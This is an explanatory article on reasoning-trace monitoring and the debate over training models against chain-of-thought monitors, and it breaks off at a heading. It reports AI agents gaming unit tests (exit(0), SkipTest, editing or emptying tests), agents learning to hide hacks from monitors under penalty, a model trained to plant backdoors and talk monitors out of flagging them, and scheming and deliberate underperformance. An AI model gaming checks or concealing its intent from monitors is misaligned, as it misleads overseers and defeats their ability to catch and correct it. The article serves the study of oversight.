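# Training on reasoning traces: the "most forbidden technique" debate

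## Reasoning traces, rewards and monitors

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers or acts. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). It is ordinary text, often far longer than the answer, in which the model may restate the problem, try an approach, find an error and start again. Developers read these traces, or have another model read them, to catch misbehaviour that the answer alone would not reveal. People disagree about whether developers should also use what they find to train the model. In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this practice "the most forbidden technique".

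### Why models write traces

Older chat models would also reason in writing if a user asked them to think step by step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that this text was weak evidence of anything, because the training that makes a chat model's answers look helpful and harmless also shapes any reasoning it writes on request. Developers train reasoning models differently, using reinforcement learning (RL), in which they give the model tasks, let it write at length, and reward it for the final answer. The trace can then take whatever form leads to good answers, and it may contain things that would lower the reward if they appeared in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

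On hard tasks, a model also has little alternative to reasoning in writing. Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, networks that pass information up through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token (a word or piece of a word). Information from the late layers can return to the early ones only through the text the model has already written. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can, by default, understand the trace. This second claim is an observation about current models, based on the fact that they learn from human writing before RL begins. A model could in principle come to use words in senses that nobody else can decode. On easier tasks, a model may still reason in writing, but it doesn't need to, so the trace is a less dependable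 basis for monitoring.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasoning trace to the internal layers of a network. Training shapes the trace to produce a high-reward output, and a monitor later uses it to predict what that output will be like. Ordinary training on the task need not preserve details that matter only to the monitor.

### One training step

Call the prompt x, the trace z and the answer y. In a common form of RL, which Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out in symbols, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt (eight in their experiments), each with its own trace and answer. A grader, which may be a program that runs tests or another model with a marking scheme, scores each attempt and returns a reward R. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each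 attempt's own to get that attempt's advantage A. If two attempts out of eight earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures one of −0.25. The update then moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(zᵢ, yᵢ | x)

where π is the probability that the model writes that trace and that answer, and ∇ marks the change in parameters that would raise it fastest. Attempts that beat the average become likelier, and the others less likely.

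The trace sits inside π together with the answer. A grader that never sees z still changes how the model writes z, because the update reinforces every token of a successful attempt, working included. What the grader's blindness does secure is that no attempt gains or loses reward for the content of its trace. The reward in that case is

R = task(y)

where task(y) is the score for the answer alone.

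### Reward hacking and the penalty for it

A score only approximates what developers want, so a model can learn to score highly without doing what they want. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) calls this reward hacking and defines it as earning high reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend. Its examples come from programming. In one, an agent is given an unfinished program and told to make it pass all its unit tests, which are small checks that the code does what it should. Instead of writing the missing code, the agent adds a few lines to the test configuration that skip every test, so no test fails even though the program still does not work.

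In OpenAI's example, the agent wrote this plan in its trace before acting on it, so a reader could have caught it. A human or automated reader of traces is called a CoT monitor. OpenAI used GPT-4o, a chat model, to monitor a reasoning model during training, and GPT-4o caught far more hacks when given both traces and actions than when given actions alone. Once a monitor flags an attempt, developers can block the action, substitute a safer one or pass the case to a person.

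They can also feed the flag back into training. The reward then becomes

R = task(y) − λ·monitor(z)

where monitor(z) is 1 if the monitor flags the trace and 0 if it does not. The number λ (lambda) sets the price of a flag in units of task reward. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 and that λ is 0.5:

| Attempt | task(y) | monitor(z) | R = task(y) | R = task(y) − 0.5·monitor(z) |
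|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hack, with the plan in the trace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hack, with no sign of it in the trace | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty gives an open hack a lower reward than an honest solution, as intended, but also a lower reward than a concealed hack. Raising λ does not fix this. When λ is above 1, an open hack scores below an honest failure, but an honest solution and a concealed hack still receive the same reward because the monitor flags neither. A model can therefore improve its score equally by ceasing to hack or by concealing its hacks. When OpenAI tested such a penalty, the model did some of both, and the monitor missed almost all the remaining cheating.

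### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

A trace is faithful if it contains the considerations that determined the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) notes that nobody can check this directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Researchers instead look for cases where a trace is unfaithful. For example, they add to a multiple-choice chemistry question the remark that a Stanford professor favours D, observe that the model now picks D more often, and check whether the trace mentions the remark. The trace is unfaithful if the remark determined the answer but the trace gives only chemical reasons for choosing D.

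Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. Emmons and colleagues have a language model grade it from 0 to 4 and also grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in a language the user cannot read has full coverage but no legibility. Five reasoning models from 2025 averaged above 97% of the maximum for legibility and above 95% for coverage on hard questions they had answered correctly. High scores on both do not establish faithfulness, since a clear and complete derivation may not be the one that produced the answer.

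*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan, Wang and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2025, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Monitorability depends on both the trace and the monitor reading it. A faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French, and a better monitor can get more out of the same text.

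How useful a trace is also depends on the property being monitored, so a trace can be unfaithful in places and still useful. A monitor that checks for test tampering needs the passage where the tampering comes up. The trace may contain that passage even if it leaves out half the arithmetic or a hint that swayed the model. Guan and colleagues point out that every other view of a model is partial too, including a record of its actions or a reading of its internal activity at one layer. Korbak goes further in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, and argues that researchers have overstated unfaithfulness by testing for it on questions the model can answer without a trace, where the written reasoning may play no part in producing the answer.

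The same argument implies that monitoring is weak where misbehaviour takes no planning, since such misbehaviour need not leave anything in the trace. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also acknowledges this limit. Guan and colleagues observed it in tasks where the model's tools were broken and it only had to claim that it had finished. Some of the traces gave no sign of the lie. A clean trace is therefore much stronger evidence of good behaviour when the task is too hard to do without written reasoning.

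### How researchers measure monitorability

Scoring a monitor requires knowing the right answer independently of the trace. Guan and colleagues determine this answer in three ways across 13 evaluations.

An intervention test changes something in the prompt, such as adding the professor's hint, and compares the model's answers with and without it. If the answers differ, the hint caused the change, and the monitor should find evidence of its influence. A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its lifetime and the distance it covers. Physicists listed three valid ways to do this using special relativity, and a correct answer counts as monitorable if the monitor can find at least one of them in the trace. An outcome-property test relies on facts about the result. If a coding task is impossible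 but all its tests pass, the model must have subverted the tests, and the monitor has to detect this from what it sees.

The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Accuracy would be misleading because models differ in how often they misbehave. If a model cheats once in a hundred attempts, a monitor that never flags anything would be right 99% of the time.

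Two of the tests need an adjustment. In process tests, a wrong answer may use a valid method but contain a mistake, so there are no clean negatives, and the researchers set the true negative rate to 1. In intervention tests, they cannot tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the matching answers. A monitor that flags that share of them gets the full sensitivity score, and one that flags fewer gets a proportionally lower score. For the true negative rate, the researchers take the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint, so that good performance on one group cannot make up for failure on the other.

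Guan and colleagues tested whether the suite would detect damage by deliberately causing some. They rewarded one model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict, and its score fell steeply as the traces shrank, eventually to single filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised another for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking, and found a small decline in only one of the 13 evaluations. They suspect that the topics came up too rarely in training for the penalty to have much effect. A narrower set of tests could have missed the change altogether.

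### Direct and indirect pressure

Training puts direct pressure on a trace when the reward depends on the trace's content. The λ penalty is the standard case. Korbak and colleagues also include rewards for valid reasoning steps, a certain style or the absence of offensive language. They include length penalties too, which Guan and colleagues treat separately from pressure on style or content. Developers may apply direct pressure for reasons unrelated to catching misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum advises them, other things being equal, not to train traces to "look nice".

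Indirect pressure covers every other way in which training or selection changes the trace. The same parameters produce both the trace and the answer, so rewarding agreeable answers can also change the reasoning in the trace, an effect called spillover. Human raters who see traces may score answers differently because of them, and a grader later trained on those scores passes on the preference without seeing any traces. When developers read traces to find flaws in their training tasks, fix the flaws and train again, they may over many rounds favour models whose hacks do not show in their traces.

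A reasoning trace can be uninformative even when the reward does not depend on it. Yan and Hewitt told models to keep answers within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it, without rewarding or penalising the content of their traces. The models learned to exceed the limit, some by a factor of three, while their traces still discussed how to stay within it. Across this task and two others, a monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. The experiment is artificial because the reward directly contradicted the instruction, but flawed graders are common in practice.

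Some papers use "direct" more narrowly, for training in which gradients flow through the monitor. This requires a differentiable monitor, and it lets the training algorithm calculate how each change in the model would change the monitor's verdict. Ordinary RL uses only the verdict, so the λ penalty there would not count as direct in this sense. Korbak and colleagues and OpenAI use the word more broadly, for any reward that depends on the trace.

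The disputed rule is that developers may read reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour but must not train the model on what they find. Its defenders hold that such training teaches a model to hide its reasoning rather than to behave better.

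## OpenAI's 2025 experiment with penalising bad thoughts

Much of the argument over this rule goes back to an OpenAI paper of March 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues. It describes two studies that readers often confuse. In the monitoring study, the researchers watched a frontier model cheat during ordinary training and measured how well another model could catch it. In the penalty experiment, they built a simpler environment and took reward away from an agent whenever a monitor flagged its trace. Only the penalty experiment produced obfuscation, and its conditions were much more artificial than those of the monitoring study.

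### Catching hacks during ordinary training

The monitoring study followed a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models of the time, on unit-test tasks like those in the previous section. The model alternated between reasoning and actions, such as opening or editing a file, and GPT-4o monitored it with a simple prompt from OpenAI.

Many of the hacks exploited a quirk of one task. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) relays several. In one, the model decompiled files containing the solution, which someone had accidentally left in the environment. In another, it wrote code to find the test file in the repository at run time and read the expected value from it. Two hacks spread to nearly all the training environments. One used exit(0), a command that ends a program and reports success, to stop before the tests could fail. The other raised SkipTest,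 an exception that causes Python to skip a test. OpenAI's staff noticed each hack as it spread and fixed the flaw that allowed it, and the hacking rate then fell sharply.

According to summaries of the paper, the monitor's recall on the two widespread hacks was 95% when it read traces as well as actions and 60% when it saw only actions. OpenAI's chart of the training run also shows the action-only monitor catching almost nothing that the other one missed. Recall is the true positive rate from the previous section and does not account for false alarms, so these figures alone cannot give a g-mean² score. Both hacks are easy to recognise once somebody knows about them, and Mowshowitz wonders why the action-only monitor did not do better. The gap does not seem limited to these hacks. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitoring actions and outputs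 alone was far less effective than monitoring traces across a much wider set of tests.

### The penalty experiment

If a monitor catches hacks this well, developers might use its flags to train agents not to hack. To test this, OpenAI set up a honeypot, a coding environment with a deliberate weakness that let the agent cheat easily by changing or disabling the tests instead of fixing the code.

The baseline agent earned reward for passing the tests and nothing else. A second agent trained in the same way except that it lost reward when the monitor flagged its trace. By readers' accounts of the paper, a flag cancelled the reward entirely. An attempt earned 1 if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag, and 0 in every other case:

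R = task(y) · (1 − monitor(z))

The monitor in this experiment read the trace but could not see the agent's actions. OpenAI restricted it this way to study pressure on the trace in isolation.

The researchers also needed to know how often the agents cheated, independently of the monitor. The honeypot was simple enough that they could tell whether an agent had cheated by looking at what it had done to the tests. Throughout training, OpenAI could therefore track honest solutions, cheating that the monitor caught and cheating that it missed.

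The baseline agent learned to cheat, did so more and more, and openly wrote down its plans. The penalty seemed to work at first, as the penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the baseline and cheated no more. Later in training, the penalised agent began to cheat in ways the monitor almost never flagged. It still cheated less than the baseline, but at what the paper calls a fairly high rate. Mowshowitz notes that honest solutions eventually became rarer in both runs. OpenAI's summary gives no figures for these curves, so it supports claims about the order and direction of the effects but not their size.

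A developer relying only on the monitor would have seen cheating almost disappear. The independent count exposed the failure, and the paper warns that such a count may be impossible to construct in practice.

OpenAI published one trace from each agent. In the baseline agent's trace, described in the previous section, the agent openly plans to skip every test. The penalised agent's trace reads like ordinary debugging. The agent considers where a value might be changing at the wrong moment and which function to correct, but then edits the test so that it no longer checks anything. The only hint of this in the trace is a few words at the end about adapting the test instead of repairing the code.

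### Why the early gain did not last

In the previous section's table, a concealed hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, but the table covers only attempts that passed the tests. A rough calculation that also includes how often each strategy succeeds reproduces the sequence OpenAI observed.

Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests with probability p, a hack always passes, and a hack escapes the monitor with probability q. Honest attempts earn an average reward of p, and hacks earn q. Early in training, the agent writes its plans openly, so q is small. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.05, honest attempts earn six times as much as hacks, and training moves the agent towards honest work. But the few hacks that escape the monitor earn the full reward, so training also reinforces whatever distinguished their traces from those of the hacks that were caught, and q rises. Once q exceeds 0.3,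 hacks earn more than honest attempts, and training pushes the agent back towards hacking, now with traces that the monitor doesn't flag.

On this account, the penalty fails soonest on tasks the agent can rarely solve. Consistent with this, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a study of the small open model Qwen3-4B, found that adding easier problems to the training mix can reduce reward hacking.

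The reward rule had another weakness, which readers noticed soon after publication. A hack that the monitor caught earned 0, the same as an honest failure. An agent with almost no chance of solving a task therefore lost nothing by trying to cheat, even if the monitor caught nine attempts in ten. A heavier penalty would change this. Under the earlier formula, task(y) − λ·monitor(z), a hack earns 1 − λ(1 − q) on average and beats honest work only when

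q > 1 − (1 − p)/λ

With p at 0.3, the agent must evade the monitor more than 30% of the time for hacking to earn more reward on average than an honest attempt when λ is 1, and more than 86% of the time when λ is 5. At the higher penalty, it might give up hacking before it had practised evasion enough to reach that level. The higher penalty also takes much more reward from an honest attempt each time the monitor wrongly flags one. OpenAI's result does not establish what would happen in a run with this penalty.

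### Filtering answers instead

Developers can also use the same monitor as a filter. They train the agent on task reward alone, then at deployment have it attempt each task several times and discard the attempts the monitor flags, which is called rejection sampling. The agent gets no feedback from the monitor, so it has no chance to learn what the monitor misses.

OpenAI compared filtering with the penalty and reported "mixed results". With little training, the penalty gave a clear improvement over the baseline. In the middle of training, filtering seems to have done better for a while, if the developer sampled enough attempts. With a lot of training, the penalised agent was fooling the monitor, and Mowshowitz concludes that filtering did not help much either.

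Filtering stops helping for a different reason than the penalty does. Filtering can only select from the attempts the agent makes, and the baseline agent made fewer and fewer honest ones. The table below uses illustrative figures, not data from the experiment, and assumes a monitor that catches 95% of hacks and raises no false alarms.

| Hacks among all attempts | Hacks among accepted answers | Attempts per accepted answer |
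|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 31% | 6.9 |
| 99% | 83% | 16.8 |

When the agent cheats half the time, the filter removes nearly all the cheating but requires about twice as many attempts. When the agent cheats 99% of the time, most accepted answers are hacks, even though the monitor is as accurate as before. Training against the monitor weakens the filter differently, by making the monitor less accurate. If the monitor's recall fell to 5%, 49% of accepted answers would be hacks even if the agent cheated only half the time.

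The developer can also see when a filter is failing, because the monitor rejects more and more attempts as cheating spreads. A failing penalty gives no such warning, because the rejection rate falls whether the agent has stopped cheating or started to conceal it.

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a similar argument by Matt MacDermott about choosing between whole models. Suppose nine out of ten training methods produce a misaligned model, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a certain test. A developer who discards every model that fails raises the chance of ending up with an aligned one from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and the test is easy to get around, the chance stays at about 10%. This result depends on the test being easy to get around, and whether that is true of any particular monitor is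 in dispute.

### What the monitor could see

The most common objection to the penalty experiment is that the monitor could not see the agent's actions. OpenAI itself acknowledges that the published hack was possible only because of this restriction. An edit that empties a test is obvious to anyone who reads the edit. Josh Levy argued in a comment on the paper that the restriction made obfuscation the easiest way to avoid the penalty, because the agent had to clean up only its trace and could leave its behaviour unchanged. If the monitor had seen both, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising the trace and the code together.

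Defenders of the result reply that the worrying hacks are those that nobody can recognise from the actions, such as a flaw hidden in thousands of lines of code. Developers need the trace most in those cases, but if training has cleaned it up, a monitor that reads both the trace and the actions will do no better than one that reads only the actions.

Anthropic ran a related experiment, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, described in the same essay. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant backdoors (hidden security holes) in code while evading monitors. Against a monitor that read both the reasoning trace and the final code, the model learned to evade detection by using its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. When it also had to get past a second monitor that judged only the code, it could not use its reasoning to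 plant backdoors more successfully without setting off the first monitor. Unlike OpenAI's experiment, this one rewarded sabotage directly, so the model could not earn a high reward honestly. Its failure under those conditions is fairly good evidence that two monitors that read different material are harder to fool than one, at least for a model of that generation.

OpenAI also used the same monitor model and prompt to judge every attempt, so the agent could adapt to that monitor's particular blind spots. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, considered the danger of training against a static monitor the paper's most important finding. A better monitor may postpone the problem without removing it. The Qwen3-4B study found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. It used both probes, which read a model's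 internal activations, and language models as monitors. Monitors suppressed hacking more strongly when they gave the model more information to learn from, but models also evaded these monitors more often.

The same study contains the clearest evidence that penalties don't always backfire. After working out these lessons in a coding environment, the researchers designed monitors for two other tasks, a medical chat in which the model could earn reward by flattering the user and a biography task in which it could earn reward by inventing facts. Hacking rates were 70% to 100% with simpler approaches and 0% with the redesigned monitors. Both environments are small, and the researchers who built them knew which hack to look for. OpenAI had the same advantage in its honeypot but would not have it in general.

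### Replications on open models

OpenAI ran its experiment on its own unreleased models, so outsiders could not repeat it exactly. Several groups have since built similar environments for models that anyone can download.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models with 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family in three environments. Each environment rewarded an answer that passed a flawed check, and the researchers used a stricter check to count hacks:

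- In the coding task, the model saw two unit tests and earned its reward by passing them. It could write a general solution or hard-code the two expected answers. A third test, which the model did not see, revealed which it had done.
- In the mathematics task, the grader accepted the correct answer and also any negative number. The researchers kept only very hard questions and hinted at the loophole in the prompt.
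- In the formalisation task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The grader checked only whether the result compiled, so the model could submit a trivially true statement that had nothing to do with the original. A language model judged whether the translation was faithful.

The monitor was a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Like OpenAI's monitor, it read the prompt and the trace but not the output. The model being trained received a higher reward when the monitor judged it honest.

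The coding task reproduced the sequence OpenAI had observed. The model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then resumed hacking while the monitor failed to detect it from the traces. In the other two environments, hacking rose more slowly with the monitor's reward than without it, and the monitor became less accurate. The researchers ran each condition three times with different random seeds and report similar results for the coding task on three further models, including one reasoning model.

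In their control runs on the mathematics and formalisation tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the model trained on task reward alone and had nothing to gain from a clean trace. Adding the monitor's reward made the drop worse. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a separate replication effort, incidentally found something similar. With a KL penalty, a common term that keeps a model close to its starting point, its models learned to hack while claiming in their traces to be solving the problem. A misleading trace at the end of a penalised run is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it, unless an unpenalised run in the same environment ends differently. OpenAI had such a comparison, and its baseline agent remained open about its hacks.

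Anwar and colleagues also graded the final traces for legibility and coverage, using Emmons and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4. Legibility was close to the maximum with and without the monitor's reward. The reward raised coverage from 0.81 to 1.67 in the coding task and from 2.13 to 3.27 in the mathematics task, but hardly changed it in the formalisation task. The reward that made the traces less truthful therefore also made them look more complete in two of the three tasks, and a developer who tracked only these two scores would have concluded that monitorability was improving.

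*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports another reproduction on open models, in two environments. One uses basic programming problems that the model can solve honestly. In the other, Largest Island, the model can get reward only by hacking, which makes p zero in the calculation above. Obfuscated reasoning appeared in both, so the effect does not require a task where cheating is the only way to succeed.

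All of these studies reproduced the basic effect, so OpenAI's result is unlikely to be peculiar to one model family. However, they share the main limitation of OpenAI's experiment, because they also used environments in which the hack was simple and known in advance.

### Hacks that need no reasoning

The paper describes the penalised agent as hiding its intent. A more modest interpretation is that training stopped the agent from mentioning its plan but didn't teach it to deceive. Emptying a test takes a line or two of code, which a capable model can write without planning it first. The baseline agent mentioned its plan because nothing discouraged it from doing so. Once mentioning the plan reduced its reward, the agent could stop doing so and still hack just as well. The rest of the trace might then be leftover text that doesn't help produce the hack.

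In that environment, a developer relying on the monitor would miss the hack under either reading, but the two have different implications for more serious misbehaviour. If the agent only dropped an unnecessary remark, the result may not extend to schemes too complicated to carry out without written reasoning. If the agent learned to reason towards a hack while writing innocent-looking text, the monitor could miss those schemes too.

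Anwar and colleagues show that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its trace to reach an answer. The trace must then carry information about the answer, but not necessarily about the property the monitor is looking for. For example, it could work out in detail what a function should return for each visible test without indicating whether the function will work on other inputs.

Two measurements from the replications help to choose between these readings, but they support different ones. Anwar and colleagues estimated how informative a trace was to the model about its own output. They compared the probability the model assigned to its output given that trace with the probability it assigned to the same output given its other traces for the same prompt. When they trained against the monitor, this estimate and the monitor's accuracy tended to fall together, with an average correlation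 of 0.84 in the coding task and 0.48 in the mathematics task. If the model had been writing its plan in a private code, the trace would have remained informative to the model even as the monitor's accuracy fell. The joint decline suggests instead that the trace was losing its connection with the answer, which fits the modest interpretation.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* trained probes on the model's internal activations from when it was writing its reasoning. The probes still detected most hacks after the monitor had stopped detecting them. Some information about the coming hack was therefore present in the model while it wrote an innocent-looking trace, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hack simply happened at the end. This does not show that the model was planning in secret, since a probe could respond to a decision already made or merely to features of the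 task that make a hack likely.

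## The rule as first stated, and the arguments for it

The argument behind the rule is older than reasoning models. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he expected advanced AI to be lethal. Item 27 concerns developers who train a system against a detector of "unaligned thoughts". Yudkowsky argued that this selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

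Yudkowsky didn't say how large the two effects are relative to each other, and most of the later disagreement is about that. His point was also largely hypothetical in 2022 because, as he complained two items earlier, nobody knew what was going on inside these systems. Reasoning traces later gave developers an easy way to detect bad thoughts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, recalls people speculating since at least 2023 that training bad thoughts out of traces would produce obfuscated bad thoughts.

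### Mowshowitz's wording

Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule in March 2025, in response to OpenAI's experiment with penalising bad thoughts. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, X is a model's final output, M is the method the model uses to produce it, and T is the technique developers use to analyse M. He says developers should train only on X, never on M or T. For a reasoning model, X is the answer, M includes the trace, and T is the CoT monitor. He argues that developers rely on T to find out when a model is misbehaving, and that training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

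This wording is broad. "Never M" rules out rewarding or penalizing a trace for its content, whether for tidy reasoning or for planning to cheat. "Never T" also covers tools that read a model's internal activations. The rule still applies if developers improve the monitor. Hobbhahn had warned against training on a static monitor, and Mowshowitz replied that training on one that developers keep updating should have essentially the same effect.

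He is less absolute about indirect pressure. He counts any change to any model based on a monitor's findings as pressure of the forbidden kind, and he expects obfuscation to become more likely as this pressure accumulates. But he also calls these bits of pressure "precious" and asks developers to use them wisely, which implies that they may use some. A literal ban would stop developers from repairing a broken test that the monitor had exposed, and would leave little point in monitoring a training run. In effect, he bans traces and monitor verdicts from the reward but allows a limited amount of indirect pressure, without saying how much.

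Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has questioned why developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its internal activations. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes his argument that all alignment training rewards some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that only evidence can settle which proxies are safe to use. Bronson Schoen replied that the order matters. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the trace that led to it, and then the model's internal activations, but each time they train on one of these, they have fewer left to check. Nanda granted that training on traces had turned out to be very different from training on final outputs. John Wentworth objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) does not rule out any proxy in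 advance, but it recommends keeping some independent measures out of training. It also argues that rewards based on internal activations are easier to justify than rewards based on traces.

### Two narrower wordings

OpenAI advises developers against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". This advice does not cover light pressure, indirect pressure or less advanced models. It is also provisional, since OpenAI hopes that researchers will find ways to optimise traces without teaching models to hide their intent. OpenAI tolerates light supervision, with "extreme caution", because a little pressure made the agent in its experiment more capable and better behaved. But it gives no test for telling light pressure from strong. To find the limit, developers would need to measure when a model begins to hide its intent, which OpenAI concedes would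 be hard.

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to "consider" how their decisions affect monitorability. They wanted developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a model's testing), and weigh the scores with other evidence when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. But a developer might accept a small fall in exchange for a large improvement in alignment from process supervision (training that rewards the reasoning as well as the result).

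Mowshowitz's rule forbids that exchange. Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible, though far from clear, that process supervision could make models much better aligned, and they warned that a firm commitment to preserve traces in their current form might rule out such methods. Bowen Baker, the first author of OpenAI's paper on the penalty experiment, was also a senior author on theirs, so the group knew of that result when they chose milder wording than Mowshowitz's.

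| Practice | Mowshowitz | OpenAI | Korbak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty for flagged traces | Never | Not until researchers understand the effects better | Only if the benefit justifies the loss of monitorability |
| Light penalty for flagged traces | Never | Yes, with "extreme caution" | Only if the benefit justifies the loss of monitorability |
| Repairing a task after the monitor exposes a flaw | Sparingly | Yes, though it may exert very slight pressure | Yes, though it may exert pressure over many runs |

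OpenAI's deliberative alignment shows how much the rule's wording matters. OpenAI gives a copy of the model written safety rules to reason about, then trains the model to imitate the resulting traces and answers without seeing the rules. This is training on M, so Mowshowitz's rule forbids it. Schoen criticises OpenAI for using the method without showing that it avoids obfuscation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers it fairly low-risk because a model imitating given traces has little freedom to discover a hidden way of reasoning. In the original version of the method, the judge in the later RL stage did not see the traces.

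### Evidence or reward

The main argument for the rule is that a monitor is more useful as evidence than as a source of reward. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott calculates that discarding failed models gives a 50% chance of an aligned one, while training against the test leaves it at 10%. He also gives an example in which Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and both test people by having them translate one sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them. Bob's method, which resembles training on a monitor's verdicts, is to put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so passers-by who speak no French look up the translation. Alice's winner probably speaks French, while Bob's is no more likely to speak it than anyone else who walked past.

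The advantage of discarding models has limits. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, discarding the failures raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. A commenter added that training methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less. Discarding is also expensive, since only 18% of models pass in MacDermott's main example and a developer would need five or six complete training runs for each model it accepted. In practice, a developer would study the failures and change its methods, which brings back some pressure to satisfy the test. MacDermott accepts this but points out that overfitting to validation tests has been a much smaller problem in machine learning than overfitting to training objectives.

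Adding independent tests quickly raises the chance that a model that passes them all is aligned. In his example, a model that passed two tests of the same quality with unrelated errors would have a 90% chance of being aligned. A developer gets this benefit only from tests it has not trained on, which is a reason to keep several out of training.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sets out the choice more formally. A scheming model pursues aims of its own while deceiving its developers. Suppose a training process produces an aligned model with probability A, a weak schemer that the monitor can catch with probability W, and a strong schemer that it cannot catch with probability S. If training against the monitor eliminates weak schemers and does nothing else, the chance of a strong schemer rises from S to

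S / (A + S)

With A at 60%, W at 30% and S at 10%, training raises the chance of an aligned model to 86% and that of a strong schemer to 14%. The hope is that training also generalises, making aligned models more likely relative to strong schemers. If R is the factor by which it multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers, then the chance of a strong schemer does not rise as long as

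R ≥ (A + W) / A

In this case R must be at least 1.5. If the monitor caught schemers in 50% of runs instead of 30%, and A were 40%, R would have to be at least 2.25. The more often a monitor finds scheming across separate training runs, the more reason a developer has to hesitate before training against it. This is counterintuitive, because one would expect more examples of bad behaviour to make better training data.

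The same arithmetic applies to discarding models that fail. In MacDermott's example, the 9% of models that are misaligned but pass the test make up half of those the developer accepts. Discarding at least leaves R at 1, whereas training against a test that is easy to get around reduces R to about one ninth, because the misaligned models that would have failed now pass too.

The model's weakness is that nobody knows how to measure R. Its author suggests training against some monitors and testing with others, but admits that the result might not carry over to new situations. The author also thinks it is reasonable to train against a monitor's findings when the failures are frequent and individually mild, such as an AI model deliberately underperforming. A flat ban would let the same minor fault keep recurring and make the AI model harder to use for safety research.

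### Damage that the monitor cannot reveal

In OpenAI's experiment, only an independent count of hacks showed that the penalised agent was still cheating. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* describes training against a monitor as destroying a measuring device. The commenter expects organisations to have incentives to claim success whether or not they have achieved it, and thinks outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim once the traces look clean.

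Schoen also thinks that before adopting a technique, developers should have to show that it doesn't cause obfuscation. He expects them instead to adopt anything that helps with capabilities or deployment unless somebody has already shown that it does. Nanda answers that outside researchers can run such tests themselves, and that showing a signal has degraded isn't enough if the signal was never much use. But he accepts that traces are easy to read and clearly useful. The argument from invisible damage is therefore stronger for traces than for many other signals, because developers have more to lose.

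### Traces as research material

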